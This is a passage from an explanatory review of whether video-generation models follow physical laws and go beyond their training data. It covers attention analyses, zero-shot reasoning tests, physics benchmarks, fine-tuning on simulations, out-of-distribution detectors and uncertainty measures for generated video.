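cos(θ · d)

where d is their distance along one axis and θ sets how quickly the term changes. Wan combines many values of θ, and overall the match tends to weaken with distance. A patch therefore attends mainly to the same place in other frames, which suits a still background better than a falling ball.

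In one failed video, the ball stopped in the air. At the second denoising step, a low position was the leading candidate for the ball in one of the later frames. By the third step, an earlier frame had settled on a higher position, and attention favoured nearby positions in the other frames. The higher position then became the leading candidate, scoring 0.33 to the lower one's 0.21 on a measure of agreement between frames.

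Li and colleagues weakened this effect by multiplying vertical and horizontal distances in the formula by 0.7, but only during the first five steps. People then judged the physics of videos made from 343 everyday prompts, without knowing which version had made each video.

| Change to the model or prompt | Physically plausible clips |
|---|---|
| None | 29.5% |
| Rescaled distances | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.6% |
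| Fine-tuning and rescaled distances | 42.0% |
| Rewritten prompts | 44.3% |
| Rewritten prompts and rescaled distances | 58.9% |
| All three | 62.7% |

Rescaling alone added 36 plausible clips without further training, so the original weights could produce better motion than they did under the standard procedure. Rewriting the prompts with more detail helped even more, probably because the model followed them better. About 60% of the clips still failed after rescaling alone, so there must be other causes.

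The explanation is less well supported than the improvement, because the detailed analysis relies mainly on the basketball prompt. For that prompt, the researchers had to tune the scaling by hand for each random start, and the motion was often unstable without fine-tuning. The larger test used one fixed scaling value and one random start per prompt.

Li and colleagues also let the model learn its own scaling during fine-tuning, but the average stayed close to 1 and physical plausibility did not clearly improve. They suggest that the training objective gives motion little weight because movement between neighbouring frames accounts for a small part of each picture. If so, a model could keep a harmful attention pattern even when trained on correct videos.

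### States, laws and unfamiliar scenes

A network can represent a ball's state, such as the speed that a probe reads, without representing the law of inertia, which determines what happens next. Similarly, a strip of film contains enough information to calculate a ball's speed but cannot continue its motion. Kneifl and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that their probes do not test whether the laws connecting these states hold inside the model.

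None of the probing, probability or attention studies tested scenes known to lie outside a generator's training range. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes on one type of scene and applied them to another in tests they describe as out-of-distribution, such as replacing the ball with a soda can or the wooden floor with a checkerboard. After they adjusted each probe's scale using ten clips from the new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan, 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5 and 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. These scenes were new to the probes, but the generators may have trained on similar ones.

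The clips of thrown balls come closer to an unfamiliar case, because gravity in them was 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared, less than 3% of its strength on Earth. But slow-motion film of an ordinary throw can look much the same, so the generators' training videos may still have included similar motion.

A more direct test would combine probes with Kang and colleagues' controlled training data. Researchers could train a model on balls moving at speeds of 1 to 4, give it opening frames of a ball at speed 6 and probe its activations as it continues the clip. If the probe reads 4, and a check shows that the probe can read higher speeds, the model has misrepresented the speed from the start. If the probe reads 6 but the generated ball slows to 4, the model has represented the speed correctly but failed to maintain it in the video.

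## Do larger models and extra training remove the failure?

Kang and colleagues' models of every size failed at unfamiliar speeds, but even the largest was small and had trained only on clips of simple shapes. Commercial generators learn from a far wider range of videos. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) that such training gives video models abilities they were not specifically trained for.

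### Solving mazes by making videos

A zero-shot task is one that a model attempts without training on it. Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave the company's video generator, Veo 3, an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the resulting video showed the solution. In one task, a red circle had to slide along the white paths of a maze to a green circle without crossing a wall.

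"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" reports results from 18,384 generated videos. In the first part of the study, Veo 3 attempted 62 tasks twelve times each. It sharpened a blurred photograph every time and showed objects falling properly in half of the clips. It showed someone using a tool to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium in 11 of 12 clips, but the tool and hand avoided passing through the glass in only one.

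The second part measured performance on seven tasks and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. On 5-by-5 mazes, Veo 3 reached 78% and Veo 2 reached 14%. Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to follow the path of language models, which learned to do many tasks after large-scale training on text. They also regard their scores as a lower bound, since a better prompt might bring out an ability that the test missed. When Veo 3 was asked to complete a symmetrical pattern of random cells, its success rate differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst prompt wording.

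The maze figures, however, count a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a maze had a 14% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 78% of the time. Veo 3's average success rate for a single attempt was probably higher than 14%, because some mazes are easier than others, but it could still have been far below 78%. Random guessing is also more likely to succeed over ten attempts. In another task, Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals from a photograph, and it produced the right number in up to 93% of cases. Random guessing would produce the right number in 11% of single attempts, but at least once in ten attempts 69% of the time.

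Repeated attempts don't help when a model makes the same mistake each time. In an analogy task, Veo 3 had to apply the change between two pictured objects to a third. It could copy a change of colour or size, but scored below the 33% expected from guessing on reflections and rotations. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts lowered that score further, because the model usually reflected or rotated the object around the wrong axis.

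A task can also be new to a model even when the pictures it requires are familiar. When Veo 3 marked the separate objects in a photograph, its overlap with the correct outlines was 0.74 on a green background and 0.66 on a white one. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because green screens are common in video production.

### Harder tests and invented rules

Later studies found the same abilities less dependable. Guo, Chen and colleagues concluded that Veo 3 was "not yet reliable" for reasoning on its own (*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, 2025). It did better on local motion and short-range spatial relations than on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry or abstract logic.

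Measured success also depends on which frames are scored. In *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 reached the correct final picture in 66% and 70% of cases, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be correct. A video can end with the correct picture even if, for example, a circle slides through a wall to get there. Wiedemer and colleagues' maze test already rejected such videos, but their analogy test scored only the last frame.

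Some of the same Google DeepMind researchers then tested two newer models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, on rules they had invented. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, scrambled the red, green and blue values of each pixel:

new red = 255 − blue
new green = green
new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

Here "mod 256" means that values above 255 start again from zero. A grass-green pixel with values (60, 160, 60) becomes a pinkish grey, (195, 160, 188). The prompt described the whole rule in words, but Omni 1.1 did no better than if it had left the picture unchanged.

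With still images, adding one example to the prompt lowered the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples did better than one in 28 of them. But an example that showed only a scrambled picture, without the original, helped nearly as much as a complete pair. A scrambled picture alone cannot show which original colour became which new one, so the improvement from one example probably came largely from copying the general look of the result. With four examples, the model may have learned some of the rule, although Hochlehnert and colleagues note that this trend alone cannot prove it.

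Hochlehnert and colleagues also used cellular automata, grids in which a fixed rule determines how the cells change at each step. Both models did better with examples than with the written rule alone. Omni 1.1's error kept falling as the number of examples grew, while Seedance 2.5's fell with the first example and then rose. The results show that a current model can adapt somewhat to an unfamiliar rule. The researchers don't expect examples to help with every task, because they think this kind of learning works within the range of the pretraining data and doesn't add entirely new abilities.

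### From rendered people to real animals

*Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that what a generator learns can carry over to new material. The researchers turned the open generator Wan 2.1 into GenCeption, a model that analyses videos instead of generating them. For example, it can estimate how far away each surface is or where a person's joints are. For most tasks, they used only computer-generated training videos, including 7,500 clips of animated people.

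GenCeption nevertheless worked on real footage. In sample results, it also handled animals, robots and scenes with several figures, although each rendered clip contained only one figure. The depth measurements are more convincing than these samples. After fine-tuning only on the 7,500 clips of people, the large version had an average relative depth error of 6.0% on KITTI, a set of real driving footage, compared with 5.9% for Depth Anything 3, a specialised model trained on about 1.2 million videos.

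Pretraining on video generation was essential. A network with the same design but random starting values barely learned from the rendered clips. VideoMAE V2, which had learned to fill in missing parts of videos, reached only 10.5% on KITTI after the same fine-tuning, but it was also a much smaller network.

However, Wan 2.1 had almost certainly trained on videos of animals and roads before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it, so the animals missing from the fine-tuning data were probably not new to the model. The pendulums of new lengths pose the same difficulty. GenCeption also only had to describe recorded events, and a model can locate a stumbling horse accurately in every frame without being able to predict whether it will fall.

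### What the newest systems claim and score

Google DeepMind says on its product page, *Gemini Omni*, that the model has "an intuitive understanding of forces like gravity, kinetic energy, and fluid dynamics", but gives no physics score. The company's model card from May, *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), lists complex motion as a remaining difficulty. In November, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a version with 15-second clips and "stronger consistency". The previous version, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, had scored well below Seedance 2.5 on the corrected Physics-IQ test.

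*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), from the company Einsia AI and two Chinese universities, directly measures whether generated videos follow physical laws. It tested eight generators, not including Gemini Omni, on 40 tasks in mechanics, optics, fluids, heat, electromagnetism and other areas. Each model made four videos per task from the same opening image and prompt, for a total of 1,280.

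The tests use relationships that software can check without knowing the scale of the picture. Two pendulums with lengths L₁ and L₂ should have periods T₁ and T₂ that satisfy (T₁/T₂)² = L₁/L₂, for example. The software measures the relative error e and converts it to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + |e|/0.20)

An error of 20% earns half marks. The physics score makes up 85% of a video's total score, and a separate rating of visual consistency makes up the other 15%. The physics score counts only if the consistency rating is at least 80 out of 100.

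Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76 out of 100, and CogVideoX-1.5 the lowest, 18.81. Measurement error probably explains little of the shortfall, because simple animations that Gao and colleagues made to obey the laws averaged 97.53 on the physics part of the score. However, such animations are easier to measure than realistic video. The table shows selected tasks for the three best models.

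| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| Freshwater ice melts in salt water | 46.9 | 0.0 | 57.5 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
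| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

The three ice tasks look similar but have different outcomes. When ordinary ice melts in a glass of water, the level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level drops, because the stone displaces less water on the bottom than it did while the ice held it up. Freshwater ice melting in salt water raises the level slightly. Seedance 2.5 did very well with ordinary ice, but its 15 points on the stone task all came from visual consistency. This would fit a model that had learned to keep the level constant without learning why. None of the eight models earned any physics points on the stone task.

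Free fall is a common event, yet the average score was only 26.6. Every clip passed the consistency check, so the ball stayed visible and moved smoothly. In sample clips from Seedance and Wan, the ball fell at a nearly constant speed instead of accelerating, according to a Chinese news report on the test, *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (机器之心, 2026). Some failures of current models therefore have little to do with rare requests, and extra training on ordinary physics might correct them.

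### Training on simulated physics

Li and colleagues tested this in the PISA experiments by fine-tuning Open-Sora on simulated falls. They then tried the model on new heights and distances, on 361 real recordings, and on simulated objects and backgrounds that were not in the fine-tuning clips. The table shows the average distance between an object's correct and generated positions, so lower is better.

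| Version of Open-Sora | Real recordings | Simulation, familiar objects | Simulation, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Fine-tuned with a motion reward | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The improvement carried over fully to new objects and partly to real footage. A falling shoe and a falling cup look different but follow nearly the same path, so a new object hardly changes the motion. The error grew for new heights, which require different motion.

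The last row adds training with a reward, a score that rises as the generated clip gets closer to the correct one. This version rewarded matching pixel movements, which improved the objects' paths but not their shapes. For new objects, the overlap between the generated and correct outlines fell from 0.129 to 0.071. A reward for matching outlines raised the overlap to 0.145 but made the path slightly worse. Le, Zhu and colleagues' physics-based rewards also helped beyond the range of their training clips, but the error there stayed well above the level that fine-tuning alone had reached within that range.

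Extra training can also improve a model's performance on some physical laws while worsening it on others. VBVR-Wan2.2, one of the eight models in Gao and colleagues' test, appears to be a version of Wan 2.2 with further training on visual reasoning tasks. It scored 95.8 on the reflection of light, where Wan 2.2 scored zero. But on a task where a ball should lose height with each bounce, it scored zero and Wan 2.2 scored 85.7. Over all 40 tasks, VBVR-Wan2.2 averaged 37.8 and Wan 2.2 averaged 35.7.

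The swinging lamp remains the most encouraging result for fine-tuning, although the new lengths changed the lamp's timing only slightly. Tian and colleagues tested Memento only on new cases of the tasks it was trained on.

### Adding a simulator or a reasoning model

A simulator applies the same equations at any speed, so it can extrapolate where a video model cannot. But when a language model writes the simulation, it has to choose the right equations and starting values. The video generator then has to make the result look realistic without changing the motion, even if the motion is unlike anything in its training data.

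Gains so far have been modest. The *PhysLoop* system added four points to Seedance 2.5's Physics-IQ score, but the overall score doesn't show whether performance improved on unusual scenes. The clearest evidence of extrapolation still comes from the program-writing method, which worked for rolling balls but not for collisions.

A reasoning model can also work out the outcome and put it in the prompt, as with the accident warnings that helped Wan-2.7 much more than the other three generators. Some products already do something similar. The service that Wiedemer and colleagues used has a language model rewrite prompts before Veo receives them, and they think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But for mazes, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the route from the image alone.

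Comparisons between such systems often depend on AI judges, which may also miss physical errors. For example, *Coda-DaVinci* (2026), which presents a method for making videos through code, uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to score physical plausibility in some of its tests. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of questions about the objects in videos, but only 64.6% of questions about the physics.

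### Can enough data cover everything?

One view of scale is that enough data turns most requests into interpolation. A model doesn't need to know the law of inertia if its training videos include balls at nearly every speed. A speed of 6 was out of range for Kang and colleagues' models only because their training clips stopped at 4. Training on more combinations of objects also made the models much better at combinations they hadn't seen. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 and the clock images from the newest generators fit this view.

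The other side argues that there will always be cases the model hasn't seen, because there are so many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are a million kinds, and each appears in one in a billion clips. Together they appear in one clip in a thousand, which is often enough to matter. A random collection of 100 million clips would include about 95,000 of these kinds. A billion clips would include about 632,000, but many would appear only once, and a model can seldom learn from one example. Most events rarer than these would still be missing.

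Scenes also have many properties. If a scene has 20 independent properties and the training data cover 90% of cases for each, only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of new scenes are familiar in every respect. This would be a bigger problem for a model that had to learn each scene as a whole. A model that handles the properties separately can combine a familiar colour, object and background without having trained on all three together.

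Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well models learn the parts of a scene separately and how often those parts affect each other. When the parts barely interact, as with objects in different places, a moderate amount of data can cover a huge number of combinations. Ice, water and stones are all common in videos, but the correct water level depends on how they interact. More data should keep reducing failures on everyday requests, but failures on requests that depend on a rare interaction will probably decrease more slowly.

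We cannot tell from commercial models how much of their progress comes from better generalisation. Puzzle videos are common online, and Veo 3's training data may have included more maze solutions than Veo 2's. The two models may also differ in training method as well as size. In its model card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind says only that the training data consisted of audio, video, images and text, with captions, and that the developers filtered the videos and removed near-duplicates. Hochlehnert and colleagues say they invented some of their tasks because they cannot make assumptions about which tasks were in their models' training data.

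### Testing a law that no camera has filmed

Researchers could test physics in the same way by inventing a law. Changing the strength of gravity is not enough, because weaker gravity looks much like slow-motion film. Veo 3 successfully showed objects falling on the Moon in half of its clips, the same share as on Earth, but Wiedemer and colleagues judged these clips by eye.

A better choice would be a law that changing the playback speed cannot reproduce. An object falling from rest under ordinary gravity covers a distance proportional to t², so its distances from the start after one, two and three equal intervals are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9. Slow motion stretches all the intervals equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. If the distance were proportional to t³, the ratio would be 1 : 8 : 27.

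The model would receive the rule in words, several example clips and the opening frames of a new clip. The new clip would show a familiar object falling from a height outside the range of the examples. Software would measure the fall, and only the first attempt would count. A ratio of 1 : 4 : 9 would mean the model had reverted to ordinary gravity. If it produced the right ratio only at heights near those in the examples, it would probably be imitating them.

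The same scenes with ordinary gravity would serve as a control. Given their scores for free fall, many current models would probably fail this control, and researchers could not then attribute their failure under the new law to unfamiliar physics. Researchers would also need to test several invented laws, since a model could match one by accident, and to keep them unpublished until after the test so that developers could not train on them.

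Simulators make such tests practical. *SmallWorlds* (2025) already tests world models in simple three-dimensional environments where the researchers know every object's position, orientation and velocity. To see whether size helps, researchers could train small and large versions of one model on the same ordinary clips and test both on the altered law. They could then keep the size fixed and add training clips with other altered laws to see whether more varied physics helps a model follow a law it has never encountered.

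## Can a user tell that a model has gone beyond its range?

Image and video generators normally don't indicate how reliable their output is. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) asked a video model to show Jeff Einstein walking on a beach. It produced a video of Albert Einstein instead, with no indication of uncertainty.

Viewers can spot some failures. For *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) gave five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the opening frames and captions of real videos with clear physical interactions. People could identify at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person videos and 93.5% of the generated first-person ones.

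But a video without visible errors can still be wrong. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) gave four video models pictures of robots at work, with prompts that stated a property the picture didn't show. One prompt said that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. All four models produced plausible pours, but the tea wasn't thick. People rated 47 of the 119 test videos as plausible, and 13 of those (28%) showed the stated property, compared with 15 of the 72 implausible videos (21%). Plausibility was therefore almost no guide to whether a model had followed the request. MAGI made 21 of the 34 plausible videos that didn't show the property, and its robots often barely moved. Without MAGI, half of the plausible videos still didn't show it.

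### Why low probability is not a simple alarm

A generative model learns which images are probable, but the probability it assigns to an image can be a very poor guide to whether that image is outside its range. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a model that can calculate an image's exact probability density, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

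The measure was bits per dimension, which is lower for more probable images. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher probability to the house numbers, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is most common when the unfamiliar images are "simpler" than the training set.

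The point where a distribution is densest can be unlike any sample from it. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 10,000 dimensions, the density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But a sample's squared length is the sum of 10,000 squared values that average 1 each, so nearly every sample lies between 98 and 102 units from the origin. Although the density there is only about e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that at the origin, the region is so much larger than the one near the origin that it contains nearly all the probability. If the values were pixels, with zero as mid-grey, samples would look like static and the densest point would be a plain grey picture, which an alarm for low density would accept.

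The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed checking whether likelihoods are close to their usual values for training data, which flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. This caught several of the cases that the simpler test had missed, but it can still miss unfamiliar images whose likelihoods are normal.

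### Detectors based on diffusion models

SCOPED, the method of Barkley and colleagues, tests typicality without calculating a likelihood. It uses the ratio

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

where s is the score and κ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the score changes around x, added up over all dimensions. For samples from the distribution, the two quantities are equal on average, so T should be close to 1. In the Gaussian example, T is ‖x‖²/10,000. It equals 1 at a distance of 100, 1.21 at 110 and 0 at the origin.

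The usual value of T varies between real datasets and models, so SCOPED calculates T for a set of reference images and flags a new image if its T is rare among them. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the more suspicious result. Calculating the full curvature would be slow, so SCOPED estimates it from random directions. The method needs two passes through the network and two derivative calculations that take a similar amount of compute.

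The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks an out-of-distribution input above an in-distribution one (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). Guessing gives 0.5. The SCOPED detector averaged 0.892 over nine pairs of datasets, but scored only 0.477 at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object.

Many other detectors add noise to an image, use the model to remove it and measure the error. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why a model can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Suppose the training data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar images lie halfway between them. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the model predicts the average, which is close to the unfamiliar images. DUO therefore also measures how strongly one of the network's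 internal layers responds to small changes in the input. *GEPC* (2026) instead checks whether the score stays consistent when the image is transformed.

The table shows results from Javid and colleagues' comparison on twelve pairs of datasets.

| Detector | What it examines | Average AUROC | Network evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | How well the model fills in erased parts | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
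| GEPC | Consistency under transformations | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | Reconstruction error | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | Uncertainty about the clean image | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | Reconstruction error and internal sensitivity | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

SCOPED averaged only 0.756 in this comparison. The extra pairs explain part of the drop, but its score for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers also fell, from 0.814 to 0.658. A detector's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the set-up. Even DUO scored only 0.544 on separating CIFAR-100 from photographs of faces.

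A detector doesn't need a generator. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how far each image lay from the reference images in the internal features of DINOv3, a pretrained image-analysis network. The method averaged 0.990 on the nine pairs used for SCOPED and needed only a single pass through the network. But it shows only that an image differs from the reference images, not whether a particular generator can handle it. SCOPED's results have a similar limitation, because Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model trained on faces throughout, even when the reference images were house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs.

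### A normal picture of the wrong thing

All these detectors test whether an image is unusual, but a model that reverts to the familiar produces a normal image. Suppose a user asks for a clock at 2:35 and the model draws one at 10:10. A detector that uses ordinary clock photographs as its reference would probably accept the picture, and might even be more likely to flag a correct one. The picture is wrong only because it doesn't match the request, while the video of the stumbling child who runs on is wrong because it doesn't match the facts.

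A detector is more useful when the input looks strange, for example when a robot's camera shows an unfamiliar kitchen. To catch reversion, a check has to compare the output with the request, other outputs or what would really happen.

### When repeated samples agree

A user can generate several results from different random starts, or seeds, and see whether they agree. Mei and colleagues turned this into a measure of uncertainty. A language model writes ten more detailed versions of a prompt, and the video model makes ten videos from each. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

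h(V | ℓ) = h(Z | ℓ) + h(V | Z)

Here ℓ is the original prompt, Z is a detailed version of it, V is a video and h is entropy, a measure of spread. h(Z | ℓ) is large for vague prompts such as "a cat doing something". h(V | Z) measures how much the videos vary once the prompt is detailed, variation that Mei and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of knowledge.

They tested the method on ordinary prompts from two video datasets. When uncertainty was higher, the generated videos tended to be less similar to the real ones. This relationship was clear in one dataset and less certain in the other. The method takes a lot of computation because it requires generating 100 videos for each prompt.

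It also fails when all the samples share the same mistake. A model's average squared error is

error = bias² + variance

and comparing samples reveals only the variance. Three models in Cazzaniga's test drew only 10:10, so their samples agreed perfectly on the wrong time. Disagreement is more informative. CogVideoX's simulated gravity changed with the random start, and a user who compared several of its videos could have noticed that the request had little effect.

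### Does the spread match reality?

Samples should sometimes disagree, because a single picture can't determine how a die will land. For *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) tested six video models on nine scenes in which the probability of each outcome is known. Each model made 32 videos of each scene from the same picture and prompt, with different seeds. The error is the total variation distance

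TV = ½ · Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|

where p̂ᵢ is the share of usable videos that show outcome i and pᵢ is its true probability. If every throw shows the same face, the distance is ½ · (5/6 + 5 · 1/6) = 0.83, which is what Veo 3.1 scored. A user who saw 32 identical results might think the model was certain, although the outcome should have been random.

The table shows three scenes in which most videos had a clear outcome. With only 32 videos, even a perfect model would not score exactly zero, so the last row gives the average distance that chance alone would produce.

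| Model | Ball at a forked ramp | Person at a junction | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-2.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| SeeDance-2.0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Perfect model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Across all nine scenes, Sadeghi and colleagues had enough usable videos for 44 tests, and 28 showed a significant mismatch. The other 16 don't prove good calibration, because 32 videos are enough to reliably detect only large errors. Results also depended on how a scene looked. SeeDance-2.0's distance was 0.27 for a realistic board on which a ball bounces down through pegs, but 0.66 for a drawn version with the same probabilities.

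Guidance contributes to the problem. In the one model where the researchers could adjust it, weaker guidance produced more varied outcomes but fewer usable videos. Details in the opening picture can also favour one outcome.

These scenes are mostly familiar, so the benchmark doesn't test models outside their training data. But it shows that agreement between seeds can mislead even for an ordinary die. A user can't run the same test on most real scenes, because nobody knows the true probability of, say, a particular child falling.

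Another approach is to train a model to predict its own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with videos of a robot arm. The model estimates the probability q that each small part of a generated video closely matches the real recording. Training penalises (q − y)², where y is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is lowest when q equals the share of similar parts that match. If 70% match, for example, an estimate of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, while an estimate of 1 has a penalty of 0.30.

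When a carrot appeared from nowhere, the resulting maps marked it as uncertain. The researchers also collected 50 real recordings with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds, clutter, target objects or grippers, and in their examples the maps again marked faulty areas. But the link between confidence and error was fairly weak on ordinary test videos, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.17 for two versions of the method. The mathematical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar cases where a user most needs a warning.

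### Automatic judges

A vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, can compare a video with the request. These models judge videos best when the questions are narrow. In CaliBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported outcomes such as the face shown on a die, and its answers matched people's on 93.8% of a sample of 162 videos.

Judging whether the physics is right is much harder. Zhang and colleagues tested ten judges on videos with errors that untrained viewers could easily see. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the errors in 74.4% of third-person videos and 90.1% of first-person ones. The judges also often invented explanations or gave the wrong time for an error. If 83.3% of third-person videos contain an error and the judge misses 74.4% of them, about 79% of the videos it accepts will be faulty, even if it never rejects a good one, so a user learns very little from its approval. Newer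 judges may do better, although the judge in the accident study was also poor at deciding whether two events matched.

More specific questions may help. Milkey and colleagues' system uses questions about particular errors instead of general realism, and combines the answers with measurements of motion. Someone still has to decide what should happen in the video. If one model both writes and applies these criteria, the same misunderstanding can affect both steps. To test for this problem, *PhyMetric* (2026) ran three judges with criteria written by four other language models, and also without criteria. Fifty people answered the same questions from the videos alone, for an independent comparison.

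### Measuring the motion

Measurements can catch errors that look natural, such as the smooth but incorrect falls in Gao and colleagues' test. *PVBench* (2026) measures individual objects in about 7,200 videos and compares its automatic scores with ratings from ten people per sample.

If the camera stays still, a user can make a simple version of this check by measuring how far an object has fallen from rest after one, two and three equal time intervals. The distances should be in the ratio 1:4:9, rather than the 1:2:3 that a constant speed would give. The user doesn't need to know the scale of the picture, as long as the fall is parallel to the image plane and air resistance is small.

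Zhang and colleagues point out that tracking objects works less well for fire or flowing liquids. A measurement also has to test the right property. If a user asks for tea as thick as molasses and the video shows it pouring like water, the tea may still obey the laws of fluid motion perfectly, so the user would have to measure how thick it appears and compare that with molasses.

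## What does this mean for scientific and other new work?

Scientists can use image and video models to depict a known phenomenon, reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements, predict the result of an experiment nobody has run, or forecast how a physical system such as a storm will develop. Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these uses than in others. An expert can check a teaching video before students see it because the right outcome is already known. A doctor usually has no correct image to compare with a reconstructed scan. Checking a predicted result requires running the experiment, and errors in a storm forecast may not be apparent until the storm arrives.

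### Videos of scientific experiments

An unpeeled orange floats in water because its peel contains air, but a peeled one sinks. In *SciWorldBench*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked Seedance 2.5 for videos of both, and the orange floated each time. Their benchmark has 222 such pairs of experiments. The two experiments in each pair differ in one condition and should have different outcomes. The prompts give the condition but not the outcome, and the model makes each video in a separate request. A vision-language model then reports which outcome each video shows, without being told the condition.

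The table shows five of the ten models tested. The last column covers only pairs in which both videos showed one clear outcome.

| Model | Correct videos | Pairs with both correct | Pairs with the same outcome twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 53.8% | 24.8% | 55.7% |
| Kling 3.0 | 45.0% | 15.8% | 66.9% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 37.8% | 9.0% | 79.3% |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.9% | 7.2% | 84.3% |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 16.2% | 1.4% | 91.7% |

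A model that ignored the condition and always clearly showed the same outcome would get half of the videos right but none of the pairs. If it instead picked one of the two outcomes at random for each video, it would get 25% of the pairs right, slightly more than Seedance did. It would also show the same outcome in both videos for 50% of pairs, and all ten models did this more often.

The set-up may have added to the repetition. Yang and colleagues used the same random seed, and therefore the same starting noise, for both videos in a pair. Starting noise largely determined the physics in some of the generators that Khanbayov and Kurban tested. In half of the pairs, both videos also began with the same picture. Seedance repeated the outcome in 67.2% of those pairs, compared with 43.8% when the difference was visible in the first frame.

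Some models could predict an outcome in words but not show it. Cosmos3-Super, which can also answer questions in text, described both outcomes correctly for 63.1% of the pairs but showed both correctly in video for 9.0%. Stating the right outcome in the video prompt raised that 9.0% to 27.5%, and raised MiniMax H3's share from 7.2% to 33.3%. So most pairs still failed even when the models didn't need to work out the science.

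Human experts also rated scientific content lower than picture quality. *Benchmarking Scientific Understanding and Reasoning for Video Generation using VideoScience-Bench* (Hu, Shankarampeta and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on physics and chemistry prompts that each involve at least two scientific principles. One prompt describes a balloon with a little water in it near a candle flame. The water should absorb heat and keep the balloon from bursting immediately. Sora 2 scored highest for showing the expected phenomenon, but its score was only 2.56 out of 4, compared with 3.71 for smooth and consistent motion.

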